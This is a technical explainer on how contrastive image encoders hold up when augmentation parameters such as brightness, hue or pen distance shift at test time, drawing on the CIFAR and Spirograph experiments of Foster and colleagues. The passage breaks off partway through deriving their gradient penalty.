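# How learned visual representations hold up when augmentation parameters shift at test time

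## Augmentation, encoders and the shift between training and test

In computer vision, an encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a vector, a list of numbers often a few thousand long. This vector is the image's representation, and other programs use it instead of the pixels. A classifier may use it to name the object in the picture, and a regression may use it to estimate a quantity shown in it. When training an encoder, engineers usually rotate, crop, rescale or recolour each image at random, so that a tilted or darkened photograph of a dog gets nearly the same representation as the original. This practice is called data augmentation.

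A team has to choose how strong these random changes are, and might rotate images by up to 15° in either direction and vary their brightness by up to 40%. But a camera in the field can tilt by 40°, and daylight varies by far more than 40% between noon and dusk. The encoder then receives larger rotations and brightness changes than it was trained on. Its representation may stay the same, change slightly, or become useless for the task.

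### Transformations and their parameters

Let $t(x, \alpha)$ be the image produced by transforming an image $x$ with parameter $\alpha$. The parameter is the angle for a rotation, the resizing factor for a change of scale, and a factor that multiplies every pixel value for a change of brightness. *Improving Transformation Invariance in Contrastive Representation Learning* (Foster, Pukdee and Rainforth, 2020) measured the effect of mismatched parameters directly. Its brightness rule was $t(x, \alpha) = \alpha x$, with any pixel value above 1 set to 1, and during training $\alpha$ was drawn from the uniform distribution $U(0.6, 1.4)$. The parameter can also be several numbers, as in the paper's colour distortion, which has four, for brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. A left–right flip has no continuous parameter.

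*ArCL* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2023), a mostly theoretical study of how encoders transfer to new data, distinguishes two terms that others use loosely. A transformation is a fixed map from images to images, such as "rotate by 12°", and an augmentation is a random draw from a set of such maps. The distinction is useful here because the way the maps are drawn can change while the maps themselves stay the same.

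### Contrastive learning and the linear probe

Contrastive learning trains an encoder without labels, and augmentation does most of the work. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, described a recipe named SimCLR, on which Foster and colleagues based their own experiments. One round of training runs as follows. Take a batch of $K$ images and make two randomly transformed copies of each. Run every copy through the encoder $f$, which gives a pair of representations $z_i$ and $z_i'$ for image $i$. Pass each representation through a projection network $g$, a small network of two layers with a shorter output (128 numbers in Chen and colleagues' default). Then compute the similarity of two copies as

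$$s(z, z') = \frac{g(z)^\top g(z')}{\tau\,\|g(z)\|\,\|g(z')\|},$$

which is the cosine of the angle between the two projected vectors, divided by a constant $\tau$, the temperature. Training adjusts $f$ and $g$ together to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \frac{\exp s(z_i, z_i')}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp s(z_i, z_j')}.$$

This is the InfoNCE loss. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) gave the loss its name and used it to train networks on speech, images and text. The fraction is the probability of correctly picking the partner of one copy of image $i$ from $K$ candidates. An encoder that gave all candidates the same similarity would have a loss of $\log K$, about 6.24 for a batch of 512. The loss drops below that as partners become more similar and copies of different images become less similar. Making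 partners similar is not enough on its own, because an encoder that mapped every image to the same vector would match partners perfectly and still have a loss of $\log K$.

The choice of transformations determines what the encoder has to ignore. Chen and colleagues found that random crops of one image mostly share a colour distribution, so a colour histogram is enough to tell images apart. They suspected that networks exploit this shortcut. Adding random colour distortion removes it, and the combination gave much better representations than cropping alone.

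Even so, a low InfoNCE loss brings weaker invariance than the formula implies. The loss compares projected vectors, and Foster and colleagues point out that $g$ can send two quite different representations to the same output. Chen and colleagues showed this happening by adding rotations of 0°, 90°, 180° or 270° to the training transformations, then training a separate small network to predict which angle had produced a given copy. The network was right 25.6% of the time from the output of $g$, against 25% for guessing, and 67.6% of the time from the encoder's own representation. Practitioners discard $g$ after training and keep $f$, so the vector they use still carries a good deal of information about orientation.

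Researchers usually judge a learned representation by fitting a linear probe, which is a linear classifier or regressor trained on the representations while the encoder's weights stay frozen. By this measure, the largest SimCLR encoder reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, matching a smaller network of the same family trained with labels. A linear probe measures only what a linear rule can extract. When van den Oord and colleagues classified speech sounds from their representations, a linear classifier got 64.6% right and a classifier with one hidden layer got 72.5%. A probe's accuracy can therefore fall under a shift in $\alpha$ either because the representation has lost the information or because it still holds the information in directions to which the probe assigns the wrong weights.

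### Invariance, equivariance and orbits

An encoder is invariant to a transformation if

$$f(t(x, \alpha)) = f(x)$$

for every image $x$ and every $\alpha$. Trained networks satisfy this only approximately. Equivariance is a looser property: the output may change with the input, provided it changes in a predictable way. A program that marks the position of the eyes in a portrait ought to be equivariant to rotation, because the marks should turn with the picture. A program that names the sitter ought to be invariant.

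The exact theory of both properties rests on groups. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein (2025), in *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning*, define a group as a set with an operation that combines any two of its elements into another element of the set. The operation has to be associative, one element has to leave everything unchanged, and every element needs an inverse that undoes it. Rotations by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° form a group $G$: two quarter turns make a half turn, and three further quarter turns undo the first. Write $r \cdot x$ for the image that results from applying the element $r$ to $x$. The orbit of $x$ is the set of all images reachable in this way,

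$$\mathrm{Orb}(x) = \{\, r \cdot x \mid r \in G \,\}.$$

Invariance then means $f(r \cdot x) = f(x)$ for all $r$ in $G$, and equivariance means $f(r \cdot x) = r \cdot f(x)$, where the $r$ on the right acts on outputs instead of images. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein use the Mona Lisa as an example. The painting's orbit under quarter turns contains four pictures, and an invariant face recogniser gives the same answer for all four.

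If an encoder were exactly invariant to a whole group of transformations, the distribution of $\alpha$ over that group would not matter, because all transformed versions of an image (its orbit) would have the same representation. Some architectures guarantee this by construction for suitable groups. Augmentation does not, and the usual augmentations are not groups. Rotations between −15° and 15° do not form a group, for example, because two rotations of 10° add up to 20°, which is outside the set. Foster and colleagues also point out that a crop cannot be undone and that repeated dimming ends in a black image. An encoder trained on a limited range of $\alpha$ has seen only part of the orbit, and its behavior on the rest depends on how the network extrapolates.

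### Three ways for the parameters to shift

Let $p_{\text{train}}(\alpha)$ and $p_{\text{test}}(\alpha)$ be the distributions of the parameter during training and at test time. A parameter shift is a difference between the two, with the transformation $t$ unchanged and the encoder left as training left it. Suppose that $\ell(\alpha)$ is the average error that encoder and probe together make on images transformed with parameter $\alpha$. The error at test time is then

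$$\int p_{\text{test}}(\alpha)\,\ell(\alpha)\,d\alpha.$$

Once training has ended, the curve $\ell$ is fixed. A shift merely changes which parts of the curve count, and by how much.

The mildest case is reweighting, in which the test parameters stay inside the trained range but occur with different frequencies. For example, an encoder might be trained on angles uniform between −15° and 15°, then tested only on angles of 10° to 15° in either direction. The test density is at most three times the training density, so the average error can at most triple. The same argument works for any ratio, and reweighting is the only case with such a guarantee, though the bound is often loose. Zhao and colleagues describe a shift of this type, in which an encoder is trained on grey digits with random colouring and tested on digits that are all red. The encoder should still work, because red was among the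 training colours. In their more general theory, contrastive learning does well on test data close to the augmented training data, even if that test data is far from the original images.

Widening extends the range around the same centre. If the encoder trained on ±15° is tested on angles drawn uniformly from ±45°, one draw in three falls inside the trained range. The other two thirds fall outside it, by 15° on average. If the probe were right 90% of the time inside the trained range and 60% outside, its overall accuracy would be 70%, but its accuracy would be close to that figure at hardly any individual angle. The mismatch is greater when several parameters widen together. If an experimenter doubles the ranges of four independent, uniformly distributed parameters, only one draw in sixteen has all four inside their trained ranges.

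Displacement moves the distribution out of the trained range, usually through a mean shift from $U(a, b)$ to $U(a+S, b+S)$. For a positive $S$ up to $b - a$, a share $1 - S/(b-a)$ of the draws stays within the trained range. For the encoder trained on ±15°, a mean shift of 15° leaves half of the draws in that range, and a shift of 30° leaves none. Because the training density is zero outside the trained range, a ratio of densities no longer bounds the error. Foster and colleagues tested both widening and mean shifts, on the small photographs of the CIFAR datasets and on drawn curves.

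How steeply $\ell$ rises outside the range has to be measured. In *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, Dinh and Deny (2026) trained a plain network on labelled handwritten digits at five orientations, from −72° to 72° in steps of 36°, and tested it at all ten orientations around the circle. Accuracy peaked inside the trained range and dropped sharply beyond it. Their encoder was a single linear layer, which is far less flexible than a large network, so the steepness of the drop is weak evidence of how large networks behave.

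### Neighbouring problems

Three other kinds of mismatch look similar but need different remedies. One is a change in the transformation $t$ itself. If an encoder trained on rotations is tested on images with fog or compression artefacts, no choice of $\alpha$ for rotations would reproduce the change.

The images before transformation can also change, for instance from photographs to drawings, while $p(\alpha)$ stays the same. Zhao and colleagues work with covariate shift in general, where the distribution of inputs changes but the rule linking an input to its label does not. A parameter shift that preserves labels is a special case that is convenient for experiments, because the experimenter knows exactly what changed and can increase the shift gradually.

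Adversarial inputs differ from parameter shifts in how the change is chosen. An attacker searches for the change that does most harm to one particular image, whereas in a parameter shift $\alpha$ is drawn at random, without regard to the image or the network, so the average error is the natural measure. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) writes natural variation as $G(x, \delta)$, where $\delta$ may be an angle of rotation, and recovers the classical adversarial perturbation as the special case $G(x, \delta) = x + \delta$. Foster and colleagues note that adversarial robustness depends on how fast the representation changes with the pixels, while robustness to transformations depends on how fast it changes with $\alpha$.

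### Where the mismatch arises

Outside the laboratory, lighting determines the brightness factor, distance from the camera determines the scale, and the orientation of the object or camera determines the angle. Dinh and Deny cite six studies from 2019 to 2025 as evidence that state-of-the-art networks are brittle when objects appear in unusual poses, scales or positions. Some of these changes fall outside $t(x, \alpha)$ as defined above, because an object that turns in depth shows surfaces that rotating the original image cannot reveal. Even small changes within the picture plane can reduce accuracy. In experiments on convolutional networks, *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that accuracy declines linearly as the rotation grows from 0° to 20° and follows a bell-shaped curve around the original scale.

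The obvious remedy is to train on a wider range of augmentations. Dinh and Deny say augmentation works best when it samples uniformly from the entire range that occurs at test time, but this is not always possible, particularly when the available examples cover only part of that range. A wide range can also make labels ambiguous. Dinh and Deny had to drop the digit 9 from their data because a rotated 9 looks like a 6. The best augmentation strength may also depend on the training method. When Chen and colleagues increased the strength of colour distortion eightfold, the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet rose from 59.6% to 63.2%, while the accuracy of the same network trained with labels fell from 77.0% to 75.7%.

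## How the shift is built and measured on CIFAR and Spirograph

Foster and colleagues trained every encoder at one strength of colour distortion, then froze the encoders and changed the strength at test time, whereas Chen and colleagues changed it during training. Foster and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard collections of 32 × 32 colour photographs with ten and a hundred classes respectively. They also built Spirograph, a synthetic dataset whose images come from a drawing program with ten known parameters, so an experimenter can shift any one parameter alone.

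### Colour distortion on CIFAR

Let $x$ be an image with red, green and blue channels $r$, $g$ and $b$ and pixel values between 0 and 1. Its greyscale version is the weighted sum $x_{\text{gs}} = 0.299r + 0.587g + 0.114b$. Brightness, as before, is a plain multiplication by $\alpha_{\text{brt}}$. The other three adjustments are

$$x_{\text{con}} = \alpha_{\text{con}}\,x + (1-\alpha_{\text{con}})\,\text{mean}(x_{\text{gs}}),$$

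$$x_{\text{sat}} = \alpha_{\text{sat}}\,x + (1-\alpha_{\text{sat}})\,x_{\text{gs}},$$

$$x_{\text{hue}} = T_{\text{RGB}}\,R(\alpha_{\text{hue}})\,T_{\text{YIQ}}\,x.$$

A contrast factor of 0 turns the image a uniform grey, a saturation factor of 0 removes the colour, and a factor of 1 changes nothing in either case. For hue, the matrix $T_{\text{YIQ}}$ converts each pixel into one lightness value and two colour values, $R$ rotates the two colour values by an angle of $360° \times \alpha_{\text{hue}}$, and $T_{\text{RGB}}$ converts the result back. After each step, the program clips values to the range 0 to 1. During training, it applies the four adjustments with probability 0.8, in the order brightness, contrast, saturation, hue, and then converts the image to greyscale with probability 0.2.

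Chen and colleagues distorted colours in a preprocessing step. Foster and colleagues made the distortion part of the network's computation because their gradient penalty requires the derivative of the representation with respect to $\alpha$. They still trained with random crops and flips, but the penalty did not cover these, and the shift tests on CIFAR distort only the colours.

One number, the strength $S$, sets all four ranges:

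$$\alpha_{\text{brt}},\ \alpha_{\text{con}},\ \alpha_{\text{sat}} \sim U(1-0.8S,\ 1+0.8S), \qquad \alpha_{\text{hue}} \sim U(-0.2S,\ 0.2S).$$

Training used $S = 0.5$, so the three factors were drawn from $U(0.6, 1.4)$ and hue was rotated by up to 36° in either direction. *Reproducing SimCLR in PyTorch* (Foster, 2020), a separate reimplementation of Chen and colleagues' method by the study's first author, uses the same rule and value in its code.

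A test with $S$ below 0.5 only changes how often values within the trained ranges occur, and $S = 0$ leaves the colours unchanged. A test with $S$ above 0.5 widens the ranges. At $S = 1$ all four ranges are twice as wide as in training, with the three factors ranging from 0.2 to 1.8 and hue rotations reaching 72°. Only one draw in 16 then has all four values within the trained ranges. For $S$ above 0.5 this share is $(0.5/S)^4$, which is already down to 20% at $S = 0.75$. These figures assume that every test image gets the four adjustments. If the test program skipped them for a fifth of the images, as the training program did, a quarter of the images at $S = 1$ would lie within the trained ranges. Foster and colleagues do not state whether they adjusted every test image.

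Strong distortion also destroys part of the image. A brightness factor of 1.4 turns every pixel value above 0.71 into 1, and a factor of 1.8 does the same to every value above 0.56. At $S = 1.25$ the brightness range reaches down to 0, which produces a black image. So no encoder, however invariant, could recover all of the accuracy lost at high $S$.

### Drawing a Spirograph image

The dataset takes its name from the toy in which a pen sits in a small toothed wheel that rolls around the inside of a ring. The pen draws a curve called a hypotrochoid. Foster and colleagues write its points as

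$$X(\theta) = (m-h)\cos\theta + h\cos\frac{(m-h)\,\theta}{b},$$

$$Y(\theta) = (m-h)\sin\theta - h\sin\frac{(m-h)\,\theta}{b}.$$

In the toy, $b$ is the radius of the wheel, $h$ is the distance from the wheel's centre to the pen, and $m - h + b$ is the radius of the ring. With $m = 4$, $b = 0.4$ and $h = 2$, the second term makes five turns for each turn of the first, and the curve has six petals that meet in the middle.

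The program draws the curve as an image by placing blurred dots at 40 points on it, given by equally spaced values of $\theta$ from 0 to $2\pi$. A dot at distance $d$ from a pixel contributes $e^{-d^2/\sigma}$ to it, so a larger $\sigma$ gives a wider blur. The pixel's intensity $i$ is the average contribution of the 40 dots, rescaled so that the brightest pixel has intensity 1. The program colours each pixel by mixing a foreground colour $(f_r, f_g, f_b)$ in proportion $i$ with a background colour $(b_r, b_g, b_b)$ in proportion $1 - i$. Four of the ten parameters are factors that a probe has to recover, and the other six are nuisance parameters, which together make up $\alpha$.

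| Parameter | Role | What it sets | Training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $m$ | factor | overall size of the curve | $U(2, 5)$ |
| $b$ | factor | radius of the wheel | $U(0.1, 1.1)$ |
| $\sigma$ | factor | blur of the line | $U(0.25, 1)$ |
| $f_r$ | factor | red in the foreground | $U(0.4, 1)$ |
| $h$ | nuisance | distance of the pen from the wheel's centre | $U(0.5, 2.5)$ |
| $f_g, f_b$ | nuisance | green and blue in the foreground | $U(0.4, 1)$ |
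| $b_r, b_g, b_b$ | nuisance | background colour | $U(0, 0.6)$ |

The Spirograph dataset has 100,000 training images and 20,000 test images of 32 × 32 pixels. For contrastive learning, two views of the same image are two drawings with the same four factors but different nuisance parameters. There is no untransformed original, since every drawing needs a pen distance and a background. The whole drawing process is differentiable, so the gradient penalty can cover all six nuisance parameters, whereas on CIFAR it does not cover crops and flips.

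### The shifts on Spirograph and what they do to the image

On Spirograph, Foster and colleagues shifted either $h$ or the background colour. For $h$, they shifted the mean by ±0.1, ±0.3 and ±0.5, and widened the range by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 at each end. For the background, they changed all three channels together, using 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for the mean shifts and for the widenings. They also call these amounts $S$, but $S = 0$ means no shift on Spirograph, whereas the unshifted value on CIFAR is 0.5.

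The largest shifts differ a good deal in how far they leave the trained range:

| Shift | Test distribution | Draws inside the trained range |
|---|---|---|
| $h$ moved up by 0.5 | $U(1, 3)$ | 75% |
| $h$ widened by 0.5 | $U(0, 3)$ | 67% |
| background moved up by 0.4 | $U(0.4, 1)$ in each channel | 33% per channel, 4% for all three |
| background widened by 0.4 | $U(0, 1)$ in each channel | 60% per channel, 22% for all three |

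A flat error curve for $h$ is weaker evidence of robustness than a flat curve for the background, because training already covered most of the test values of $h$.

Moving the background up by 0.4 gives it exactly the distribution of the foreground, $U(0.4, 1)$. In training, the curve is brighter than its background in 17 of 18 draws for any one channel, and the two differ by 0.41 on average. After the shift, the curve is brighter only half the time, and the average difference is 0.20. This harms the score in two ways. First, an encoder that tracks the brighter of the two red values would recover $f_r$ well in training but fail in half of the shifted images, where it would track the background instead. Second, where foreground and background nearly match in all three channels, the curve fades from the image, and no encoder can restore it.

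Such near-matches are rare, but they can dominate the mean squared error. The difference is below 0.05 in all three channels in about 0.4% of the shifted images, compared with 0.02% of the training images. If a probe could do no better on those shifted images than guess the average of $m$, whose variance is 0.75, they would add 0.003 to the mean squared error. That is about four times the error of 0.0007 on $m$ that the plain contrastive encoder, trained without the gradient penalty, has without a shift.

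Shifts in $h$ can also hide a factor. At $h = 0$, the second terms of the equations vanish, the curve becomes a circle of radius $m$, and the image no longer depends on $b$. Both the widening by 0.5 and the mean shift of −0.5 bring $h$ down to 0. When $h$ equals $m$, all 40 dots fall on the same point. This already happens occasionally in training, and raising $h$ by 0.5 roughly doubles the frequency of near-collapsed curves.

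The widened background range also doesn't match the stated rule, which turns $U(a, b)$ into $U(a-S, b+S)$ and would give $U(-0.4, 1)$ for $S = 0.4$. Foster and colleagues report $U(0, 1)$, presumably because negative colour values have no meaning and they kept the lower end at 0. This raises the mean of each channel by 0.2, from 0.3 to 0.5, which is half the largest mean shift they tested. Any increase in error under this "variance" shift could therefore come from the wider range, the brighter background, or both.

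### Accuracy and squared error

On CIFAR, the basic score is the accuracy of a linear classifier on the representations. On Spirograph, it is the squared error of four linear regressions, one for each factor. Foster and colleagues fitted both kinds of probe with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, and averaged the scores over three training runs. For the encoder, they used ResNet50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, on CIFAR and the smaller ResNet18 on Spirograph.

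A regression that always guessed the average would have a squared error equal to the variance of the factor: 0.75 for $m$, 0.083 for $b$, 0.047 for $\sigma$ and 0.03 for $f_r$. Measured against these values, the plain contrastive encoder leaves less than 0.2% of the variance of $m$, $\sigma$ and $f_r$ unexplained, and 13.5% of the variance of $b$. One likely reason for the larger error on $b$ is that 40 dots are too few to show all the turns the pen makes around the wheel's centre, which number 30 when $m - h = 3$ and $b = 0.1$. When the four errors are added up or averaged, as Foster and colleagues do in some of their plots, the result mostly reflects the error on $b$, the size of the wheel, which contributes 93% of the unshifted total for this encoder.

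### Measuring invariance in the representation

Task scores give only indirect evidence of invariance. For a direct measure, Foster and colleagues scale each representation to length 1,

$$\tilde z(\alpha) = \frac{f(t(x,\alpha))}{\|f(t(x,\alpha))\|},$$

and take its dot product with a random vector $e$ whose entries are 1 or −1 with equal probability. The conditional variance is

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{x,e}\Big[\operatorname{Var}_{\alpha}\big[\,e\cdot\tilde z(\alpha)\,\big]\Big].$$

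On CIFAR the crop and flip stay the same while the colour parameters vary. For a fixed image, the random vector $e$ reduces $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of $\tilde z$ over $\alpha$, to one number, $e^\top \Sigma\, e$, which is the variance of $e \cdot \tilde z$. Averaging over $e$ cancels the covariances between different coordinates and leaves the sum of the coordinates' variances.

The result has a simple interpretation. A variance is half the expected squared difference between two independent draws, and two vectors of length 1 have a squared distance of 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between them. Hence

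$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde z(\alpha) - \tilde z(\alpha')\|^2 = 1 - \mathbb{E}\,[\cos(\tilde z(\alpha), \tilde z(\alpha'))].$$

So $V$ is 0 for a perfectly invariant encoder and cannot exceed 1. It resembles the similarity in the InfoNCE loss, except that it compares the encoder's outputs instead of their projections. On Spirograph, the plain contrastive encoder had a conditional variance of 0.789. The average cosine similarity between representations of two drawings with the same factors but different nuisance parameters was therefore only 0.21, even though training had pulled their projections together.

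To estimate $V$, one draws $L$ parameter values for each of $K$ images and computes ordinary sample variances, which requires $LK$ passes through the encoder. This is practical for an evaluation but too slow for every training step. A low value also needs checking, since an encoder that maps everything to the same vector has $V = 0$.

The second measure reverses the usual task. Fit a linear regression that predicts $\alpha$ from the representation, and compare its squared error with that of a constant guess. The higher the error, the less information about $\alpha$ a linear rule can extract. The best constant is the mean of each parameter, and its error is the variance, which for $U(a, b)$ equals $(b-a)^2/12$. On CIFAR three parameters have range 0.8 and one has range 0.2, so the reference value is

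$$\frac{1}{4}\left(3\cdot\frac{0.8^2}{12} + \frac{0.2^2}{12}\right) = 0.0408.$$

On Spirograph, $h$ has range 2 and the five colour parameters have range 0.6:

$$\frac{1}{6}\left(\frac{2^2}{12} + 5\cdot\frac{0.6^2}{12}\right) = 0.0806.$$

The plain contrastive encoder scored 0.0353 on CIFAR-10, 13% below the reference. A fitted regression can score slightly above the reference, as it did for the penalised encoders, because the reference is a theoretical optimum and the regression trains for a finite number of steps.

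The parameters contribute unequally to both averages. Hue accounts for only 2% of the CIFAR reference, so the average error would drop by just 0.0008 even if the hue rotation could be predicted exactly from the representation. On Spirograph, $h$ makes up 69% of the total. The regression is also linear, so it can miss nonlinear dependence on $\alpha$. On Spirograph, the plain encoder's error was 0.0751, only 7% below the reference, although its conditional variance was close to the maximum. Its representation varied a great deal with $\alpha$, but mostly in ways the regression does not pick up. A representation can therefore be far from invariant even when its error equals the reference value.

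Both measures are defined with $\alpha$ drawn from the training distribution, so they describe invariance only inside the trained range. An encoder could score perfectly on both and still have representations that change abruptly just outside that range. To measure the effect of a shift, an experimenter has to recompute them with $\alpha$ drawn from the test distribution or test performance on the task itself.

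### Identical predictions from different representations

Nor does steady performance on the task prove that a representation is invariant. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, gives a short construction that separates the two. Write a classifier as $c(f(x))$, where $f$ is the encoder and $c$ the final layer that turns a representation into a prediction. Now append any further quantity $q(x)$ to the representation, and let the final layer ignore it:

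$$f^q(x) = (f(x), q(x)), \qquad c^q(u, v) = c(u).$$

The predictions are the same for every input, shifted or not. But if $q$ changes when the image is transformed, the new representation is not invariant, even if the old one was. Sevetlidis calls the set of all encoder–classifier pairs with the same predictions a fiber, and proves that predictions determine a property of the representation exactly when all permitted pairs in the fiber agree on that property. Predictions therefore don't determine whether a representation is invariant unless the set of permitted pairs is restricted. One sufficient restriction is to require a final layer that never maps two different representations to the same output. An ordinary linear layer from 512 numbers to ten class scores can map different representations to the same output.

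Sevetlidis applied the construction to CIFAR-10 and to STL-10, a similar dataset with larger images. The encoder was a convolutional network trained with labels, and $q$ consisted of 128 numbers from a second model trained to encode which transformation an image had undergone. Appending $q$ left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 93.13% and changed no predictions, as expected from the algebra. The accuracy of a linear probe for the type of transformation (flip, colour change, crop or rotation) rose from 59.5% to 79.1%. The distance between the representations of an image and its recoloured copy, relative to the length of the original's representation, grew by 0.154. This distance also grew for the other three transformations, and the increases were larger on STL-10. Appending 128 random numbers instead left the probe at 59.4%, so the extra length of the vector does not explain the improvement.

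Relative distances can make a representation look more invariant even when nothing has been removed from it. In a variant of the experiment where the appended numbers were a colour histogram, the relative distance under colour changes grew by 0.135, but the distance under rotation fell by 0.037. Rotation hardly affects a histogram, so the histogram probably lengthened the vectors without moving them further apart. Conditional variance also divides by length, so it can fall for the same reason.

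This construction proves only what is possible, and nobody would build such a classifier in practice. Sevetlidis studied ordinary training by comparing networks trained with different extra constraints on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds. The comparison used versions whose accuracy and loss on validation data were close to those of a plain network. Average test accuracy varied little between methods, from 87.7% to 89.0%, but the relative distance between an image and its transformed copies varied much more, from 0.28 to 0.44. The spread over ten training runs was about 0.1 for each method, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

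### A fixed probe or a refitted one

When the test parameters shift, the experimenter can keep the probe that was fitted before the shift or fit a new one on shifted images. A fixed probe corresponds to a deployed system that meets new conditions without warning. A refitted probe needs labelled examples from the new conditions and measures how much useful information the representation still holds in linear form. If $E_S(w)$ is the error of a probe $w$ under the shift, $w_0$ the old probe and $w_S$ the best new one, then

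$$E_S(w_0) = E_S(w_S) + \big[E_S(w_0) - E_S(w_S)\big].$$

The first term is error that no linear probe can avoid, because the information is missing from either the image or the encoder's representation of it. The bracket is error from weights that no longer fit. Suppose that brightening the images added the same vector $d$ to every representation. A refitted probe would absorb $d$ in its constant term and lose nothing. The fixed probe would be off by $w_0 \cdot d$ on every image, which might be enough to misclassify most of them. The same encoder would then look robust with a refitted probe and fragile with a fixed one. The choice of probe matters similarly in Sevetlidis's construction, where the old final layer doesn't use the appended numbers but a refitted probe can.

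Foster and colleagues fitted the probe on untransformed training images for the ordinary CIFAR scores. For the shift tests, they state that the encoders were trained with the original distribution, but they do not specify which images they used to fit the probes. A fixed probe is the more natural reading because Foster's reimplementation of SimCLR also fits its CIFAR-10 probe without augmentation, but that code belongs to a different project and is not conclusive. Spirograph has no untransformed images, so the equivalent would be a probe fitted on drawings from the original ranges. Foster and colleagues specify only that the regressions used the same settings as before. If they refitted the probes, their curves would show how much information survives the shift and would understate the error of a deployed system. Zhao and colleagues did refit the probe in their tests on modified CIFAR images,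 so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

### Absolute scores and drops

Suppose one encoder falls from 95% to 80% under a shift and another from 90% to 78%. The first is more accurate both with and without the shift, though it loses 15 points to the second's 12. Someone choosing an encoder to deploy needs the absolute score under the expected shift. The drop is more informative about whether a training method makes representations more robust, because a method that improves accuracy everywhere will also score higher under the shift.

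Foster and colleagues plot absolute performance, and their penalised encoders are already ahead without any shift. The gap is therefore evidence of added robustness only if it widens as $S$ grows. Comparing drops in accuracy can also mislead, because an encoder with a constant output shows no drop even though its output carries no information about the image.

With squared errors, the size of a performance drop depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. If one encoder's error rises from 1.0 to 3.0 and another's from 0.1 to 1.0, the second has the smaller increase, but its error has grown tenfold while the first's has only tripled. This matters on Spirograph because the plain encoder's unshifted errors range from 0.00002 for the red value $f_r$ to 0.011 for the wheel radius $b$. A rise of 0.001 would be negligible for $b$ but would multiply the error on $f_r$ more than fortyfold.

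## Penalising how fast the representation changes

On Spirograph, contrastive training brought the projections of matching drawings close together but left the encoder's representations of them far apart. Foster and colleagues tried to reduce this variation directly by adding a loss term that penalises how fast the representation changes with $\alpha$. The penalty only covers parameters drawn from the training distribution, but it can help under a parameter shift if a representation that changes slowly inside the trained range also changes slowly outside it.

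### Why a low contrastive loss leaves room for variation

InfoNCE depends on the representation $z$ only through the projected vector $g(z)$. By the chain rule, a small change in $\alpha$ moves that vector at the rate

$$\frac{\partial g(z)}{\partial \alpha} = J_g(z)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial \alpha},$$

where $J_g(z)$ is the matrix of derivatives of $g$'s outputs with respect to its inputs. The product is zero when the representation stays still, but also when it moves in a direction to which $g$ does not respond. There are many such directions. A ResNet50 encoder outputs 2,048 numbers and a typical projection network reduces them to 128, so at any point at least 1,920 independent directions leave the projected vector unchanged to first order. Foster and colleagues note that some projections do preserve distances approximately, but need far more than 128 outputs to do so.

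Chaudhry (2026) proves in *The Geometry of Projection Heads* that if the output of a smooth projection network $g$ is locally invariant to a transformation, its Jacobian $J_g$ must satisfy $J_g v = 0$ for every direction $v$ in which the transformation moves the representation. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the mean squared spread of rotated copies of an image fell from 0.0225 before the projection to 0.0010 after it. The projection network had 512 inputs and 2,048 outputs, so it learned this contraction rather than being forced into it by too few output dimensions.

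However, most of that contraction was not specific to rotation. Distances between rotated copies shrank by a factor of 4.8, but distances between classes also shrank by a factor of 3.9. The ratio of between-class distance to rotated-copy distance therefore rose only from 2.04 to 2.50, with standard deviations of 0.52 and 0.72 over 15 sets of rotated copies. The experiment is good evidence that the encoder's representation still varies with rotation, but much weaker evidence that the projection removes rotation selectively.

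Foster and colleagues applied their penalty to $z$ and left $g$ and the InfoNCE loss unchanged. They kept $g$ because Chen and colleagues had tried dropping it and comparing the representations themselves, which lowered linear-probe accuracy by more than 10 points compared with their usual projection network. Using a linear projection instead lowered it by about 3 points.

Chaudhry regards the same slack as useful. On this view, the projection network provides the required invariance, so the encoder can keep information that a later task may need, such as coat colour for telling cat breeds apart. *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (2025) likewise cites earlier work in which features taken before the projection generalised better and were more robust. A penalty on $z$ removes some of this protection, so it suits transformations that the experimenter is confident are irrelevant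 to the task.

### From a variance to a penalty

Foster and colleagues use $\alpha$ for the parameters they differentiate with respect to and $\beta$ for the rest, such as whether to flip the image. They aim to reduce the conditional variance $V$, the average variance over $\alpha$ of $F(\alpha, \beta, x, e) = e\cdot\tilde z$, where $\tilde z$ is the normalised representation and $e$ is the vector of random signs. Without the normalisation, the encoder could lower the penalty by shrinking all its representations, and $g$ could undo the shrinking before the InfoNCE loss was computed.

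Estimating $V$ from sample variances, with 100 parameter values for each of 512 images, would take 51,200 encoder passes per training step. Foster and colleagues avoid this in two steps.

They begin by rewriting the variance. Let $F$ and $F'$ be the values at two independent draws $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$, and let $\mu$ be their common mean. Then

$$\tfrac12\mathbb{E}\big[(F-F')^2\big] = \tfrac12\mathbb{E}\big[(F-\mu)^2\big] + \tfrac12\mathbb{E}\big[(F'-\mu)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(F-\mu)(F'-\mu)\big].$$

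The first two terms each equal half the variance. The last term is zero because the draws are independent, so the right-hand side equals the variance.

Next they replace the difference by its first-order approximation,

$$F(\alpha') - F(\alpha) \approx \nabla_\alpha F(\alpha)\cdot(\alpha'-\alpha),$$

which gives

$$V \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\big(\nabla_\alpha F(\alpha)\cdot(\alpha'-\alpha)\big)^2\Big].$$

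The second draw $\alpha'$ no longer has to go through the encoder. It appears only in a dot product of two short vectors, with four entries on CIFAR and six on Spirograph. The program can evaluate $F$ and its gradient once per image and then draw as many values of $\alpha'$ as it likes. For a batch of $K$ images with $L$ draws each, the estimate is

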